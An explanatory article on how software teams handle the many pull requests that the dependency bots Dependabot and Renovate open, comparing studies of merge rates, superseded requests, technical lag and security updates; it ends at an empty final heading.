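# How developers handle large volumes of pull requests from Dependabot and Renovate

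## What do Dependabot and Renovate do, and how many pull requests do they open?

Dependabot and Renovate are bots that keep the outside libraries in a software project up to date. When a newer version of a library appears, the bot writes the change needed to adopt it and opens a pull request, which the project's developers can accept or reject. Dependabot belongs to GitHub, the largest site where developers keep and discuss code, and is built into it. Renovate is an open-source program from the software security company Mend, and works on GitHub as well as on rivals such as GitLab and Bitbucket. Both bots date from 2017, so there is a record of almost ten years of how developers have handled machine-written changes, starting well before AI coding agents (AI systems that write and propose code changes by themselves) came into use.

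### Dependencies, versions and lockfiles

A dependency is outside software, usually a library, that a project needs to build or run. A typical project has tens to thousands of them, according to *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022), a study of Dependabot in 1,823 projects. Developers choose only some of these. The rest are indirect dependencies, which the chosen libraries need.

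Kula and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found outdated dependencies in 81.5% of 4,600 Java projects. They attributed this to developers not knowing about new releases and not wanting the extra work. Dependabot and Renovate tell developers about new releases and do some of the extra work for them.

Many publishers number their releases using semantic versioning, a major.minor.patch convention. A patch update, such as 10.6.1 to 10.6.2, should only fix bugs. A minor update, such as 4.21.2 to 4.22.3, may add features. Only a major update, such as 9.39.5 to 10.14.0, should contain a breaking change, which makes code that relies on the library fail or behave differently. Publishers who use the convention commit to these rules, but nothing enforces them.

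Many projects record their dependencies in two files. The manifest lists the direct dependencies, often with a range of acceptable versions. In npm, the package system for JavaScript, "^1.0.0" allows any version from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. The lockfile records the exact version of every package, direct or indirect, that the installation tool picked, so that every machine installs the same set. An update can change either file or both. With the range above, updating to 1.2.0 only requires a change to the lockfile, but updating to 2.0.0 requires an edit to the manifest. By default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot options reference*, Dependabot raises an application's range to start at the new version, and widens a library's range where it can, so that both old and new versions qualify.

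The bot submits its edit as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. Developers see the edit as a diff, a comparison of old and new lines, and it takes effect only when someone merges it. Most active projects have continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change and marks it as passing or failing.

### One pull request from release to merge

The pull request "Bump autoprefixer from 10.6.1 to 10.6.2", listed in Ecosyste.ms's open index of Dependabot activity, has a typical life cycle. It proposes an update to Autoprefixer, a small tool that adapts web page styling to different browsers.

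After the publisher uploads version 10.6.2 to the npm registry, Dependabot can find it at its next check, when it fetches and parses each project's dependency files and looks for anything out of date or insecure. GitHub (2019) described this check as daily, but teams now set the interval. By default, the bot ignores a release for its first three days, which GitHub calls a cooldown. It then edits the version line and the lockfile on a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code), looks up the release notes and opens a pull request with the notes attached. GitHub estimated in *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* that a person would need only a few minutes for all this, so the time saved comes from the bot doing it repeatedly.

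Renovate works in much the same way. Its author, Rhys Arkins, explained in the SurviveJS interview *renovate* that it scans the manifests, checks the registry for newer versions, makes a branch for each upgrade, and opens the pull request either immediately or once the tests have finished. By default, it opens the pull request immediately, and Renovate's *Configuration options* points out that the developer is then notified before there is a test result to act on. Teams can instead set Renovate to wait until the tests have finished, until they have passed, or until a person has approved the update.

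After CI runs, someone may merge the pull request, or a rule set by the team may merge it automatically. Someone may also close it, or it may stay open because nobody responds. The bot itself may close it because version 10.6.3 has come out or a developer has made the update by hand. This is called a superseded pull request, so a closed bot pull request doesn't necessarily mean that someone rejected it. Renovate adds "autoclosed" to the title of a superseded pull request, unless a person has added commits to the branch, in which case it leaves the pull request open and marks it "abandoned".

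Pull requests also create extra work while they wait. Two updates to the same project usually edit the same lockfile, so merging one often puts the other in conflict. The bot then rebases the second, rebuilding it on top of the updated code, and CI has to run again. Renovate's *Noise Reduction* guide describes lockfile conflicts as frequent. In the worst case, every merge means rebasing and retesting all the other open pull requests. Five pull requests then need five test runs at the start, four more after the first merge, then three, two and one, for a total of 15. For *n* open pull requests the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so ten would need 55.

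### Version updates and security updates

A version update moves a dependency to a newer release for no particular security reason. A security update replaces a version that has a known vulnerability with a fixed one. Dependabot treats the two as separate services, and they behave differently enough that statistics combining them can be misleading.

Dependabot's version updates begin when a team adds a configuration file, dependabot.yml, to its project. They upgrade the dependencies in the manifest to the latest release. Security updates don't need this file. GitHub checks projects against its database of known vulnerabilities and alerts the owners, who can have Dependabot open pull requests with the fix. These pull requests also cover indirect dependencies in the lockfile, and they upgrade only to the lowest version that fixes the vulnerability. For example, if a project uses version 4.1.0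 of a library, a flaw was fixed in 4.1.3, and the latest release is 5.0.0, the security update proposes 4.1.3, while the version update proposes 5.0.0, which may break the project.

Security updates arrive in bursts, since one flaw in a popular library affects everyone who uses it. In 2018, GitHub sent more than 10 million security alerts for a little over 1,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly ten thousand each. Even so, security updates are a small share of Dependabot's pull requests. He and colleagues collected 540,665 Dependabot pull requests from before February 14, 2022, and found that 37,313 of them, or 6.9%, were security updates. Nearly all of the volume therefore comes from version updates. GitHub shows the security label only to a project's administrators, so the researchers matched each pull request against the vulnerability database. They counted one as a security update if the old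 version had a known flaw, the new version fixed it, and the flaw was already public when the bot opened the request.

### From Greenkeeper to the built-in Dependabot

Greenkeeper, one of the first bots for updating dependencies, started in 2015 and served JavaScript projects. Neighbourhoodie's *10 Years Since Greenkeeper* (2025) reprints a company update from that first year, which said that the service had sent more than 20,000 pull requests in about ten weeks and that some users already found the number off-putting. The company responded by letting projects keep their version ranges and alerting them when a new release within the range broke something.

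Renovate was first released in January 2017. Arkins had switched off automatic updates on a website project because no existing service could handle several packages in one repository. Arkins then spent half a day on a browser bug caused by a dependency, which the dependency's publisher had already fixed. Arkins wrote a script to prevent a repeat, and it became Renovate. Mend later bought the project and made its paid versions free.

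Dependabot's first merged pull request was in April 2017. GitHub bought the bot in May 2019, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Dependabot's Impact on Vulnerability Mitigation*, and celebrated the millionth merge about two years after the first. GitHub's built-in version came out on June 1, 2020, and the older app, Dependabot Preview, shut down in August 2021. Greenkeeper closed on June 3, 2020, two days after the built-in version came out. In its closing notice, Greenkeeper said that dependency updates had become a standard part of larger platforms and that it needed a bigger partner to keep up. It advised its users to move to the security company Snyk.

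By then dependency bots made up most of the bot activity on GitHub. He and colleagues cite a count by Wyrich and colleagues in which six of the seven bots with the most pull requests were dependency bots, with about 3 million pull requests from Dependabot and 1.2 million from Dependabot Preview. In *Dependency management bots in open-source systems*, Erlenhov and colleagues (2022) examined 54 tools from a dataset of supposed bot activity and found that ten acted with some independence, nine of which were dependency bots. They also followed five dependency bots through 93 projects and found that 77% of the projects had tried more than one.

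### The settings that control volume

The number of pull requests a team sees depends on the bot's settings for how often it checks, how many requests it may have open at once, and which dependencies it covers. The table gives the defaults as of late 2026, from GitHub's reference, Renovate's configuration pages and Renovate's *Bot comparison*. The *Bot comparison* is a competitor's account of Dependabot, though its maintainers invite corrections.

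| | Dependabot | Renovate |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | On an interval the team must choose, from every weekday to once a year | As often as its host runs it; Mend's hosted app refreshes its queue hourly |
| Open pull requests at once | 5 version updates | 10 |
| New pull requests per hour | No setting | 2 |
| Security updates | Exempt from the limit | Exempt from the limit on open requests |
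| Related packages | One pull request each, unless the team defines groups | Known families of packages share one |
| Overview of pending updates | None | Dependency Dashboard |

Both bots let a team name dependencies to leave out. Dependabot has an allow list and an ignore list, and each can select dependencies by name, with wildcards, or by the size of the version change. The allow list can also separate software that runs in the finished product from tools that only developers use. If an update matches both lists, Dependabot ignores it. A team can turn off version updates for a package manager, and still get security fixes, by setting Dependabot's pull request limit for it to zero.

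Renovate once had no built-in limit on open pull requests, although the standard configuration that many teams adopted allowed 20. In December 2021, *feat(preset)!: decrease prConcurrentLimit to 10* (Krivtsov, 2021) cut that to 10, and a later change, Renovate's *feat(config)!: non-zero defaults for PR concurrent, hourly limits*, made 10 open and 2 an hour the default for everyone. The hourly limit matters most on the first day. Without it, a project with years of neglected dependencies would get every overdue update at once, and the test runs could swamp its CI. Even with both limits, Renovate's makers say users are commonly delighted by the automation at first, then within days or weeks feel that "this is getting overwhelming".

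Limits hide the updates they hold back. In early versions of Renovate, according to Mend's *Introducing Renovate's "Master Issue"*, a user had to read the logs to learn that an update was waiting. The Master Issue became the Dependency Dashboard, a single page in the project's issue tracker that lists updates the bot is holding back, those with an open pull request, and those that somebody closed. Ticking a box next to a closed update brings it back. The dashboard is part of the recommended setup in Renovate's *Full Config Presets*. Teams can also require approval there before the bot opens a pull request. Renovate's guide to the dashboard advises against requiring approval for all updates, because people forget to look, but suggests it for major updates, which often need work by hand.

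Changing settings across many repositories takes more work with Dependabot than with Renovate. In *Why I recommend Renovate over any other dependency update tools*, Tanna (2024) describes introducing Dependabot at the food delivery company Deliveroo, on a team with about 30 repositories. Each repository needed its own handwritten configuration file. After about a week, the team wanted less noise from some of them and had to open another round of pull requests to change the files. Renovate detects a project's dependencies itself, proposes a starting configuration in an onboarding pull request, and lets many repositories share one set of rules. Tanna is openly enthusiastic about Renovate, but the extra work with Dependabot results from its design rather than personal taste.

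A hypothetical project with 60 direct dependencies, each publishing one release a month, would receive 60 pull requests a month, or nearly three per working day. Switching from daily to weekly checks would not change the total, because each dependency would still have one new release a month, but the requests would arrive in batches of about 14. A longer interval lowers the total only for dependencies that release more often than the bot checks. For example, a library with weekly releases produces about four pull requests a month under daily checks and one under monthly checks.

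The limit on open requests works differently. If this team merges and closes nothing, Dependabot reaches five open pull requests within three days and stops, and the other 55 releases that month produce none. If the team merges or closes one a day, Dependabot opens roughly one new one a day, however many releases are waiting. Once the limit is reached, the number of pull requests depends mostly on how fast the team clears them. Teams that respond promptly therefore receive more pull requests and weigh more heavily in any pooled count of Dependabot's output.

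### How many pull requests projects receive

He and colleagues found a mean of 304 Dependabot pull requests per project and a median of 204, with some projects receiving thousands. Their data run to February 2022 and cover only the built-in Dependabot, which had then been out for about 20 months. The median project therefore received at least ten pull requests a month, or a little over two a week, and more if it adopted the bot late. These added substantially to the ordinary flow of work, since the median project had 12 contributors and four commits (saved changes) a week.

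To be included, a project needed at least ten merged Dependabot pull requests, at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), a Dependabot configuration file and steady activity over the previous year. These criteria exclude projects that tried Dependabot briefly and gave up.

Most of the pull requests were for JavaScript packages. Projects using npm made up 44.1% of the sample, but npm packages were the subject of 64.9% of the pull requests. For Maven, the main package system for Java, the figures were 12.3% and 3.9%. Dividing each system's share of pull requests by its share of projects suggests that an npm project received four to five times as many pull requests as a Maven project, though this is a rough estimate because a project can use several systems. One surveyed developer also said that "JS is much more noisy than Ruby".

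The packages at the top of the list are also telling:

| Package | What it is for | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| @types/node | Type descriptions that help editors and compilers check code | 29,352 |
| eslint | Checks code for style and likely mistakes | 13,193 |
| @typescript-eslint/parser | Lets eslint read TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript | 11,833 |
| @typescript-eslint/eslint-plugin | Extra eslint rules for TypeScript | 10,917 |
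| webpack | Bundles code for delivery to browsers | 9,484 |

These five, out of 15,390 different dependencies, account for about 14% of all the pull requests. All five are mainly development tools, which help programmers write and package code and seldom run in the finished product. People disagree about whether such tools need prompt updates, and He and colleagues saw their high ranking as a first warning sign of noise. A team could remove a good part of the bot's pull requests with one line in its configuration.

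Newer counts cover far more projects and show far fewer pull requests per project. By late 2026 the Ecosyste.ms index held 10,660,955 Dependabot pull requests from 1,504,978 repositories, or about seven each. Ecosyste.ms' *About Dependabot Tracker* gives GitHub's public event stream as the source, so the index includes any public repository where the bot has acted, even class exercises and abandoned experiments that may have received a single security fix. The average of seven therefore describes GitHub as a whole, and the median of 204 is a better guide to what an active team faces. The index's merge figures are unreliable. Between an earlier snapshot and the late 2026 one, pull requests rose by almost 3 million but merges rose by only 1,582, so the index must have stopped recording most merges.

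The repositories with the most Dependabot pull requests on the Ecosyste.ms list include well-known projects such as the application generator JHipster, with 1,242, and the file-sharing server Nextcloud, with 1,031. They also include a program for managing character sheets in a role-playing game, which has four stars and has received 1,192.

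## How many bot pull requests are merged, and what happens to the rest?

Developers merge most of the pull requests that Dependabot opens in active projects, usually within a day. In large studies, about 60% to 70% of Dependabot's pull requests are merged. Published merge rates for other dependency bots and other samples range from 17% to 98%. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose their projects and how often the bots close their own pull requests, so a low merge rate is weak evidence that developers didn't want the updates.

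### Merge rates by bot and sample

The oldest merge rate is also one of the lowest. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) covers 2,578 JavaScript projects that had received at least one pull request from Greenkeeper, a bot then about two years old. Developers merged only about a third of the bot's pull requests. A project needed just one star and 20 commits to qualify, so the sample includes teams that tried the bot and ignored it.

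He and colleagues found a merge rate more than twice as high for Dependabot. In their sample, which runs to February 2022, developers merged 70.13% of 502,752 routine pull requests, a count that excludes security updates.

For *Gerenciamento Automatizado de Dependências* (2025), Estevão, Lott and colleagues collected up to 10,000 pull requests from each of the 500 most-starred projects on GitHub. Dependabot had opened 40,292 of these, across 232 projects. Developers merged 59.5% of the Dependabot pull requests, 38.5% were closed without being merged, and 2.0% were still open. The merge rate in individual projects ranged from 22% to 100%, with a median of 58.43%. The researchers selected pull requests by author alone, so their sample probably includes both security updates and version updates.

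Two 2026 studies by the same research group cover communities that build scientific software. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines Galaxy, a platform for running data analyses in a web browser. Galaxy developers merged 68.61% of the 790 Dependabot pull requests created by March 31, 2026. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines nf-core, a collection of shared analysis pipelines, where developers merged 72.13% of Dependabot pull requests and 98.46% of those from Renovate. These rates may not carry over to other projects, because each community has its own habits of testing and review.

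Erlenhov and colleagues, whose data end in March 2021, also found Renovate ahead in merge rate. Developers merged 76% of its pull requests, and it was the only one of five dependency bots to have more than half of its pull requests merged. For Depfu, a smaller service, the rate was 17%.

| Study | Bot | Sample | Data run to | Merged | Typical time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin | Greenkeeper | 2,578 npm projects | 2017 | 32% with an automatic build, 27% without | – |
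| Erlenhov and colleagues | Renovate | 39 projects | March 2021 | 76% | – |
| Erlenhov and colleagues | Depfu | 16 projects | March 2021 | 17% | – |
| He and colleagues | Dependabot | 1,823 active projects | February 2022 | 70.13% | Median of 4 hours |
| Estevão and colleagues | Dependabot | 232 of the 500 most-starred projects | 2025 at the latest | 59.5% | 67.9% within a day |
| Alam and colleagues | Dependabot | Galaxy | March 2026 | 68.61% | Median of 8 hours |
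| Alam and colleagues | Dependabot | nf-core | 2026 at the latest | 72.13% | Median of 13 hours |
| Alam and colleagues | Renovate | nf-core | 2026 at the latest | 98.46% | Median of 10 hours |

### How the choice of projects moves the rate

He et al. included only projects with at least ten merged Dependabot pull requests, partly to avoid teams that adopt the bot's changes in ways GitHub doesn't record as a merge. But this rule raises the merge rate. For example, if one project merges 90 of 100 pull requests and another merges 5 of 100, their combined rate is 47.5%. The rule excludes the second project, which raises the rate to 90%.

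The rule also excludes small projects that received fewer than ten pull requests and merged them all, but these would add little to a pooled count. On balance, the 70% figure applies to teams that use Dependabot routinely, and it is probably too high as an estimate for all teams that have enabled it.

Erlenhov and colleagues used looser criteria to select projects. They started from the most-watched projects with at least one commit from the bot, then required 100 issues or pull requests involving bots. In that sample, developers merged no more than about half of Dependabot's pull requests. Changes to Dependabot may explain some of the difference from He and colleagues' figure, since the older data go back to 2017 and include Dependabot Preview.

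Busy projects have little effect on the pooled merge rate in Estevão and colleagues' sample, even though a few of them supply many of the pull requests. NestJS, a JavaScript framework, received 3,321 of the 40,292 pull requests and merged 2,276 of them. Leaving it out lowers the overall rate only from 59.5% to 58.7%.

### How superseded pull requests lower the rate

Suppose a library publishes version 3.1.0 on the 1st of the month, 3.1.1 on the 8th, 3.1.2 on the 15th and 3.1.3 on the 22nd. Suppose also that there is no cooldown, so Dependabot opens a pull request on the day of each release. When the team looks at its dependencies on the 23rd, Dependabot has already closed the first three pull requests, each when the next release appeared. The team merges the fourth.

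If three of four pull requests are closed and one is merged, the merge rate is 25%, even though the project now runs the newest version and nobody rejected an update. A team that merged each pull request on the day it arrived would have a merge rate of 100% and end the month on the same version, but it would have done four reviews and four test runs instead of one. More generally, a team that merges once for every *n* releases has a merge rate of 1/*n*, however up to date it is afterwards.

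Merge lag, the time between opening and merging a pull request, has the opposite problem, because it can be short even when a team waits a long time for an update. The team in the example has a merge lag of one day, because the pull request it merged was opened on the 22nd. But its copy of the library had been out of date since the 1st. Merge lag leaves out the other three weeks because it doesn't count the three pull requests that were closed.

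Libraries that publish several versions in quick succession make this worse, because a team needs to merge at most one of the resulting pull requests. Greenkeeper users told Mirhosseini and Parnin that some package authors were "trigger happy", so a single change could bring three to five pull requests in a row. The popular `request` library, for example, had one release to remove leftover debugging code and another, minutes later, to remove a comma.

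Renovate avoids much of the problem. By default, it keeps one branch for each dependency and major version, and updates the open pull request when a newer release appears. In the example above, it would open one pull request, update it three times, and have a merge rate of 100%. Part of its lead over Dependabot therefore comes from reusing pull requests rather than from developers accepting more updates. The nf-core figures fit this explanation. Of the pull requests that had been merged or closed, 22.81% of Dependabot's were closed without being merged, compared with 1.56% of Renovate's.

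It's unclear how much of the gap this explains, because Alam and colleagues didn't separate closures by the bot from closures by people. Renovate's users may also have set it up differently, for example by having pull requests merge automatically. In nf-core, 99.51% of pull requests with that setting were merged. Alam and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusted for auto-merge, the repository and the target branch. Being a Renovate pull request still multiplied the odds of a merge by 6.59, while being a Dependabot pull request multiplied them by 0.27. So neither auto-merge nor the choice of repositories seems to explain the whole difference, though the regression couldn't adjust for how each bot replaces its own pull requests.

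### Fast merges and slow closures

When developers merge a routine Dependabot update, they tend to do it quickly. The median merge lag in He and colleagues' data was 0.18 days, or about four hours. The mean was higher, at 1.76 days, because a minority of updates took weeks or longer to merge.

Estevão and colleagues also found that most merges were quick and a few took much longer. Of 23,980 merges, 16,294 came within 24 hours and 550 took more than 30 days. The slowest took 370 days. It was a pull request in the code formatter Prettier for a major update to a small package that lists valid HTML tags.

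In He and colleagues' data, pull requests closed without a merge stayed open longer than merged ones, with a median of 3.00 days and a mean of 8.63. The reported effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.91, means that a randomly chosen closed pull request would have been open longer than a randomly chosen merged one about 95% of the time.

In a survey by He and colleagues of 131 developers from the projects they studied, about 85% agreed that they respond fast when an update is safe to merge, and about 63% agreed that they ignore an update or respond more slowly when it isn't. The pull requests they ignore stay open until the bot closes them as superseded, so their time to close depends largely on how often the library publishes and how often the bot checks. If a library releases weekly, an ignored pull request stays open for about a week. The three-day figure therefore shouldn't be read as time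 developers spent deliberating.

### What happens to the unmerged ones

Published counts often don't separate pull requests that developers refused from those that were superseded or ignored. Estevão and colleagues, for example, label all 15,512 closed pull requests in their sample "rejected", although the bot itself will have closed many of them.

He and colleagues found some human activity on 72.2% of pull requests, and in 77.8% of those cases it came within a day. They counted any human action visible in the pull request's history, including adding a label or assigning a reviewer. This definition seems to include merging. If so, most of the activity was simply merging, since 70.13% of the requests were merged.

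By a rough estimate, about two thirds or more of the unmerged pull requests had no visible human activity. Of all the pull requests, merged or not, 27.8% had none. Third-party tools automatically merged 8.17%, and some or all of those may be included in the 27.8%. That leaves at least 19.6% of the total with neither a merge nor any human activity, out of the 29.9% that went unmerged. Someone may still have read these pull requests, because reading leaves no trace.

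He and colleagues read the histories of ten unmerged pull requests that had closed after some human activity. Dependabot had closed nine of them as superseded. In five of the ten, developers had started a discussion, assigned a reviewer or done similar work. In the other five, they had only given the bot a command, such as to rebase.

With a sample of only ten closures, the true share closed by the bot could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, even if the sample was random. The sample also includes only closures with human activity, and the bot's share is presumably higher among pull requests that nobody touched. None of these studies counted at scale who closed each pull request, although GitHub records it. Such a count would show how many of the 30% to 40% of pull requests left unmerged were refused by developers.

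Some teams use Dependabot's pull requests only as notifications. They never intend to merge them and instead update everything themselves with the package manager. One developer in He and colleagues' survey wrote, "We just use it for notifications about updates, but do them manually". Another waited until something needed updating and then updated everything at once. Such teams can keep every dependency up to date while merging almost none of the bot's pull requests.

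Failing tests explain only a minority of the unmerged pull requests in the Greenkeeper data. Among pull requests with an automatic build, 24% failed, and developers merged 2% of those failures anyway, in some cases to test the update more thoroughly by hand. Developers merged 32% of all pull requests with a build, and nearly all of those had passed, so they left about six in ten of the passing pull requests unmerged. The age of the data matters here because dependency bots were new and many of these projects were only lightly committed to Greenkeeper.

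Developers do refuse some pull requests deliberately. Estevão and colleagues noticed many major updates among the unmerged pull requests they inspected, which makes sense because breaking changes can require a lot of work. They didn't measure merge rates by size of update, so this is an impression from reading examples.

Few pull requests stay open. In Estevão and colleagues' sample, 2.0% were open when the researchers collected the data. Going by the nf-core percentages, about 7% of Dependabot's pull requests were open there, and hardly any of Renovate's. Even a few can matter to a team, because neglected version updates count towards Dependabot's limit on open pull requests.

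### Bots compared with people

In most comparisons, developers merge people's pull requests more often than bots'. In the Galaxy repositories, developers merged 88.74% of 44,785 pull requests by people, compared with 68.61% for Dependabot and 63.72% for other bots. In nf-core, the rate for people was 96.93%, above Dependabot's 72.13% but below Renovate's 98.46%.

The gap was wider in an earlier comparison, cited by He and colleagues, of 20.6 million pull requests across GitHub. They dated from January 2019 to May 2020, just before the built-in Dependabot came out. About 72.5% of human pull requests were merged, compared with 37.4% of bot pull requests, which came mostly from dependency bots. People commented on 23.4% of the human pull requests and 2.2% of the bot ones.

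These comparisons are between very different kinds of work. A person usually opens one pull request for a change they want, revises it when reviewers object, and can ask a colleague to look at it. Dependabot opens one for every new release, whether or not anyone asked for it, so a newer pull request can replace one that is still open. People rarely open pull requests that they know will be replaced. Replacement alone could therefore produce a large gap in merge rates, even if maintainers treated bots and people identically.

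The human authors are also mostly insiders. In Galaxy, 90.82% of pull requests from project members and owners were merged, compared with 50.95% of those from authors whom Alam and colleagues class as external. Dependabot's merge rate falls between the two. The external group may include some bots, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the figures suggest that it would be fairer to compare b
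 pull requests with those from outside contributors than with those from core developers.

The Galaxy data give little support for another possible explanation, that maintainers care less about dependency updates than about fixes and features. Alam and colleagues used software to sort the pull requests by subject. The group on dependency updates and CI automation, which includes changes by both people and bots, had a merge rate of 87.63%, compared with 86.31% for all pull requests. Maintainers there seem quite willing to accept dependency work in general.

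Merge rates also differ too much between bots for a single figure to describe them all. In nf-core, maintainers merged 51.94% of pull requests from bots other than Renovate and Dependabot, with a median merge time of almost five days. The same maintainers merged nearly everything from Renovate, typically within about ten hours. The usefulness of a change and the work it creates appear to matter more to them than their opinion of bots in general.

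Merged pull requests from bots and people take a similar amount of time to merge. In Galaxy, the median merge time was 0.29 days for people's pull requests and 0.33 for Dependabot's, a difference of about an hour. In nf-core, it was 0.39 days for people's, 0.43 for Renovate's and 0.54 for Dependabot's. The older GitHub-wide comparison found a larger gap. People took an average of 14 minutes to merge human pull requests and about ten hours to merge bots'. But the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations, so merge times varied far more within each group than between them.

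Unlike the other studies, Erlenhov and colleagues found that developers merged about half of the human pull requests in their sample and a similar share of the bot pull requests. However, their human sample contains only issues and pull requests in which a dependency bot took part or was mentioned, and they note that it doesn't represent human contributions in general.

### Do projects end up more current?

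Merge rates are a poor guide to whether a project is up to date, so it's better to look at the dependencies themselves. Mirhosseini and Parnin compared their Greenkeeper projects with 3,619 projects that displayed a badge from a service called David-DM and a control group of 1,273 projects with neither tool. The badge is a small image on the project's page that turns red when dependencies are out of date. The researchers recorded every version change in the history of each project's manifest. The table gives their averages for a dependency in a project.

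| | Greenkeeper | Badge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 3.56 | 3.11 | 2.26 |
| Downgrades | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| Upgrades left after cancelling one for each downgrade | 3.24 | 2.91 | 2.16 |
| Days between updates | 85 | 113 | 114 |

Projects with Greenkeeper upgraded 1.6 times as often as the control group, or 1.5 times as often after allowing for downgrades. They were more likely to use recent major versions of some libraries. For example, 50.4% used version 4 of lodash, a collection of general-purpose functions, against 29.5% of the control group. The spread of major versions differed significantly between the two groups, at the 1% level, for only three of the seven libraries examined.

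The badge group upgraded 1.4 times as often as the control group, even though a badge doesn't change any code or open any pull requests. The badge may work by reminding or embarrassing developers, but people who install either tool probably also care more about their dependencies to begin with. The groups differed in other ways too: the Greenkeeper projects averaged 360 stars and the control projects 186. Because the study compares different projects, it can't separate the effect of Greenkeeper from the kind of team that chooses it. If the badge group is a fair stand-in for teams that care, the pull requests led to only about 14% more upgrades.

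Faster upgrading also brought more reversals. The Greenkeeper projects had 136,459 upgrades and 22,063 downgrades, or about one downgrade for every six upgrades. A downgrade typically came two or three days after the upgrade, and Mirhosseini and Parnin concluded that developers were undoing updates that had broken their code. That is plausible for many cases, but they also counted narrowing the range of allowed versions as a downgrade, and developers may do that out of caution.

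They report 35% more downgrades with Greenkeeper than without it. Spread over all the dependencies that had upgrades, 22,063 downgrades would average about 0.6 each, well short of the 1.61 in the table, so the table's average seems to leave out dependencies that were never downgraded. If so, the 35% is the difference in downgrades per dependency among those downgraded at least once. The difference in the chance that any given upgrade goes wrong may be larger or smaller.

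### Technical lag before and after Dependabot

He and colleagues followed the same projects over time, which deals with some of these problems. They measured technical lag, the number of days by which a project's versions trail behind the latest releases. For a project *p* at time *t* with *N* direct dependencies, the formula is:

lag(*p*, *t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(0, *L*(*d*) − *A*(*d*))

Here *L*(*d*) is the release date of the latest version of dependency *d* at time *t*, *A*(*d*) is the release date of the version the project uses, and the sum runs over all *N* dependencies. The maximum prevents a dependency from contributing a negative value, which could otherwise happen when a publisher keeps fixing an old series and the project uses, for example, version 0.9.8, released after 1.0.0.

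For example, a project might have three dependencies. The first is current and contributes 0 days. The second uses a version released on March 1, and the latest version was released on March 31, so it contributes 30 days. The third uses a fix for an older release series, published ten days after the latest version, so its difference of −10 days counts as 0. The project's lag is 30/3, or 10 days. If negative differences were not counted as 0, the lag would be 20/3, or about 7 days.

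He et al. calculated this for 613 npm projects. They excluded projects that had switched from Dependabot Preview, were less than 90 days old when they adopted the built-in version, or dropped it within 90 days.

| | 90 days before adoption | Day of adoption | 90 days after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lag in days | 73.68 | 48.99 | 25.38 |
| Median lag in days | 16.27 | 13.96 | 3.62 |

Mean lag nearly halved in the 90 days after adoption, from 48.99 to 25.38 days, and the share of projects with no lag rose from 25.9% to 35.7%. But the mean had fallen by about as much in the 90 days before, when these projects weren't yet using the built-in bot. The median fell by about 2 days before adoption and by about 10 afterwards. So the typical project did become more up to date with Dependabot, but much of the drop in the mean could be a continuation of the earlier decline.

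To allow for the earlier trend, He and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. This fits one straight line to the lag before adoption and another to the lag after it, and treats any jump between them as the effect. They measured each project every 15 days and fitted this model:

lag = α + β × time + γ × adopted + θ × time since adoption + error

Time is the number of days since the start of the 180-day window, and "adopted" is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards. The estimated jump, γ, was −31.2 days, with a standard error of 5.7. The estimated slopes, β and θ, were both slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the face of it, lag dropped by about a month when a project adopted the bot.

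Dependabot may not have caused the whole jump. Teams choose when to adopt it, and they may well do so in the same week that they decide to clean up their dependencies. Any updates they make by hand that week count toward the jump. The study had no comparison group of similar projects that didn't adopt a bot, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for differences such as the type of project or dependency. They also fitted the lines with ordinary least squares, which treats repeated measurements of one project as independent and so tends to make an estimate look more precise than it is.

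The model's fit isn't very close either. With the published coefficients, it gives a mean lag of about 13 days at the end of the window, roughly half the 25.38 days that He and colleagues measured. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

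## Do developers treat security updates differently?

Developers merge a slightly larger share of security updates than of routine ones, but take longer on average to merge them. How quickly a project fixes a vulnerability depends heavily on how its team handles updates in general. The severity of the vulnerability also seems to matter, though findings differ on how much.

### Merge rates for security updates

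*On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) covers 15,243 security pull requests that Dependabot Preview opened in 2,904 JavaScript projects between June 2017 and April 2020. Developers merged 65.42% of those that were no longer open, usually within a day. The merge rate falls to 55.8% when the 2,240 still open are included.

*Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2023) covers 978 active JavaScript projects. The researchers chose the year from June 2019 to May 2020 because GitHub's built-in service offered only security updates then, so they couldn't mistake version updates for security updates. For *Dependabot and security pull requests* (2024), Rebatchi, Bissyandé and Moha collected 401,236 security updates from across GitHub.

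| Study | Data from | Security updates | Merged, out of all | Merged, leaving out those still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfadel and colleagues | June 2017 to April 2020 | 15,243 | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mohayeji and colleagues | June 2019 to May 2020 | 4,416 | 54.1% | 57.0% |
| He and colleagues | Up to February 2022 | 37,313 | 74% to 76% | – |
| Rebatchi and colleagues | 2024 at the latest | 401,236 | 25.3% | 36.5% |

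The choice of projects probably explains most of the spread. The sample in He et al. overrepresents teams that like the bot, while the GitHub-wide sample includes many unmaintained projects.

Researchers have counted who closed the unmerged pull requests for security updates, but not for routine ones. Rebatchi and colleagues found that Dependabot itself closed 92% of these security pull requests and developers closed 8%. Developers therefore actively turned down about 3.5% of all security updates in that sample, while 31% were still open.

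Alfadel and colleagues read the comments on 4,440 closed security updates and found much the same. In 50.8% of cases a newer pull request had replaced the old one, and in 30.1% someone had already updated the dependency. Another 6.6% were for a dependency the project had since removed, and 6.4% conflicted with another package's version requirements. Failed tests accounted for 3.2%. These reasons come mostly from the bot's own closing messages, so if a developer disliked an update and waited for the next one, the first would be counted as replaced.

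### Do security updates get priority?

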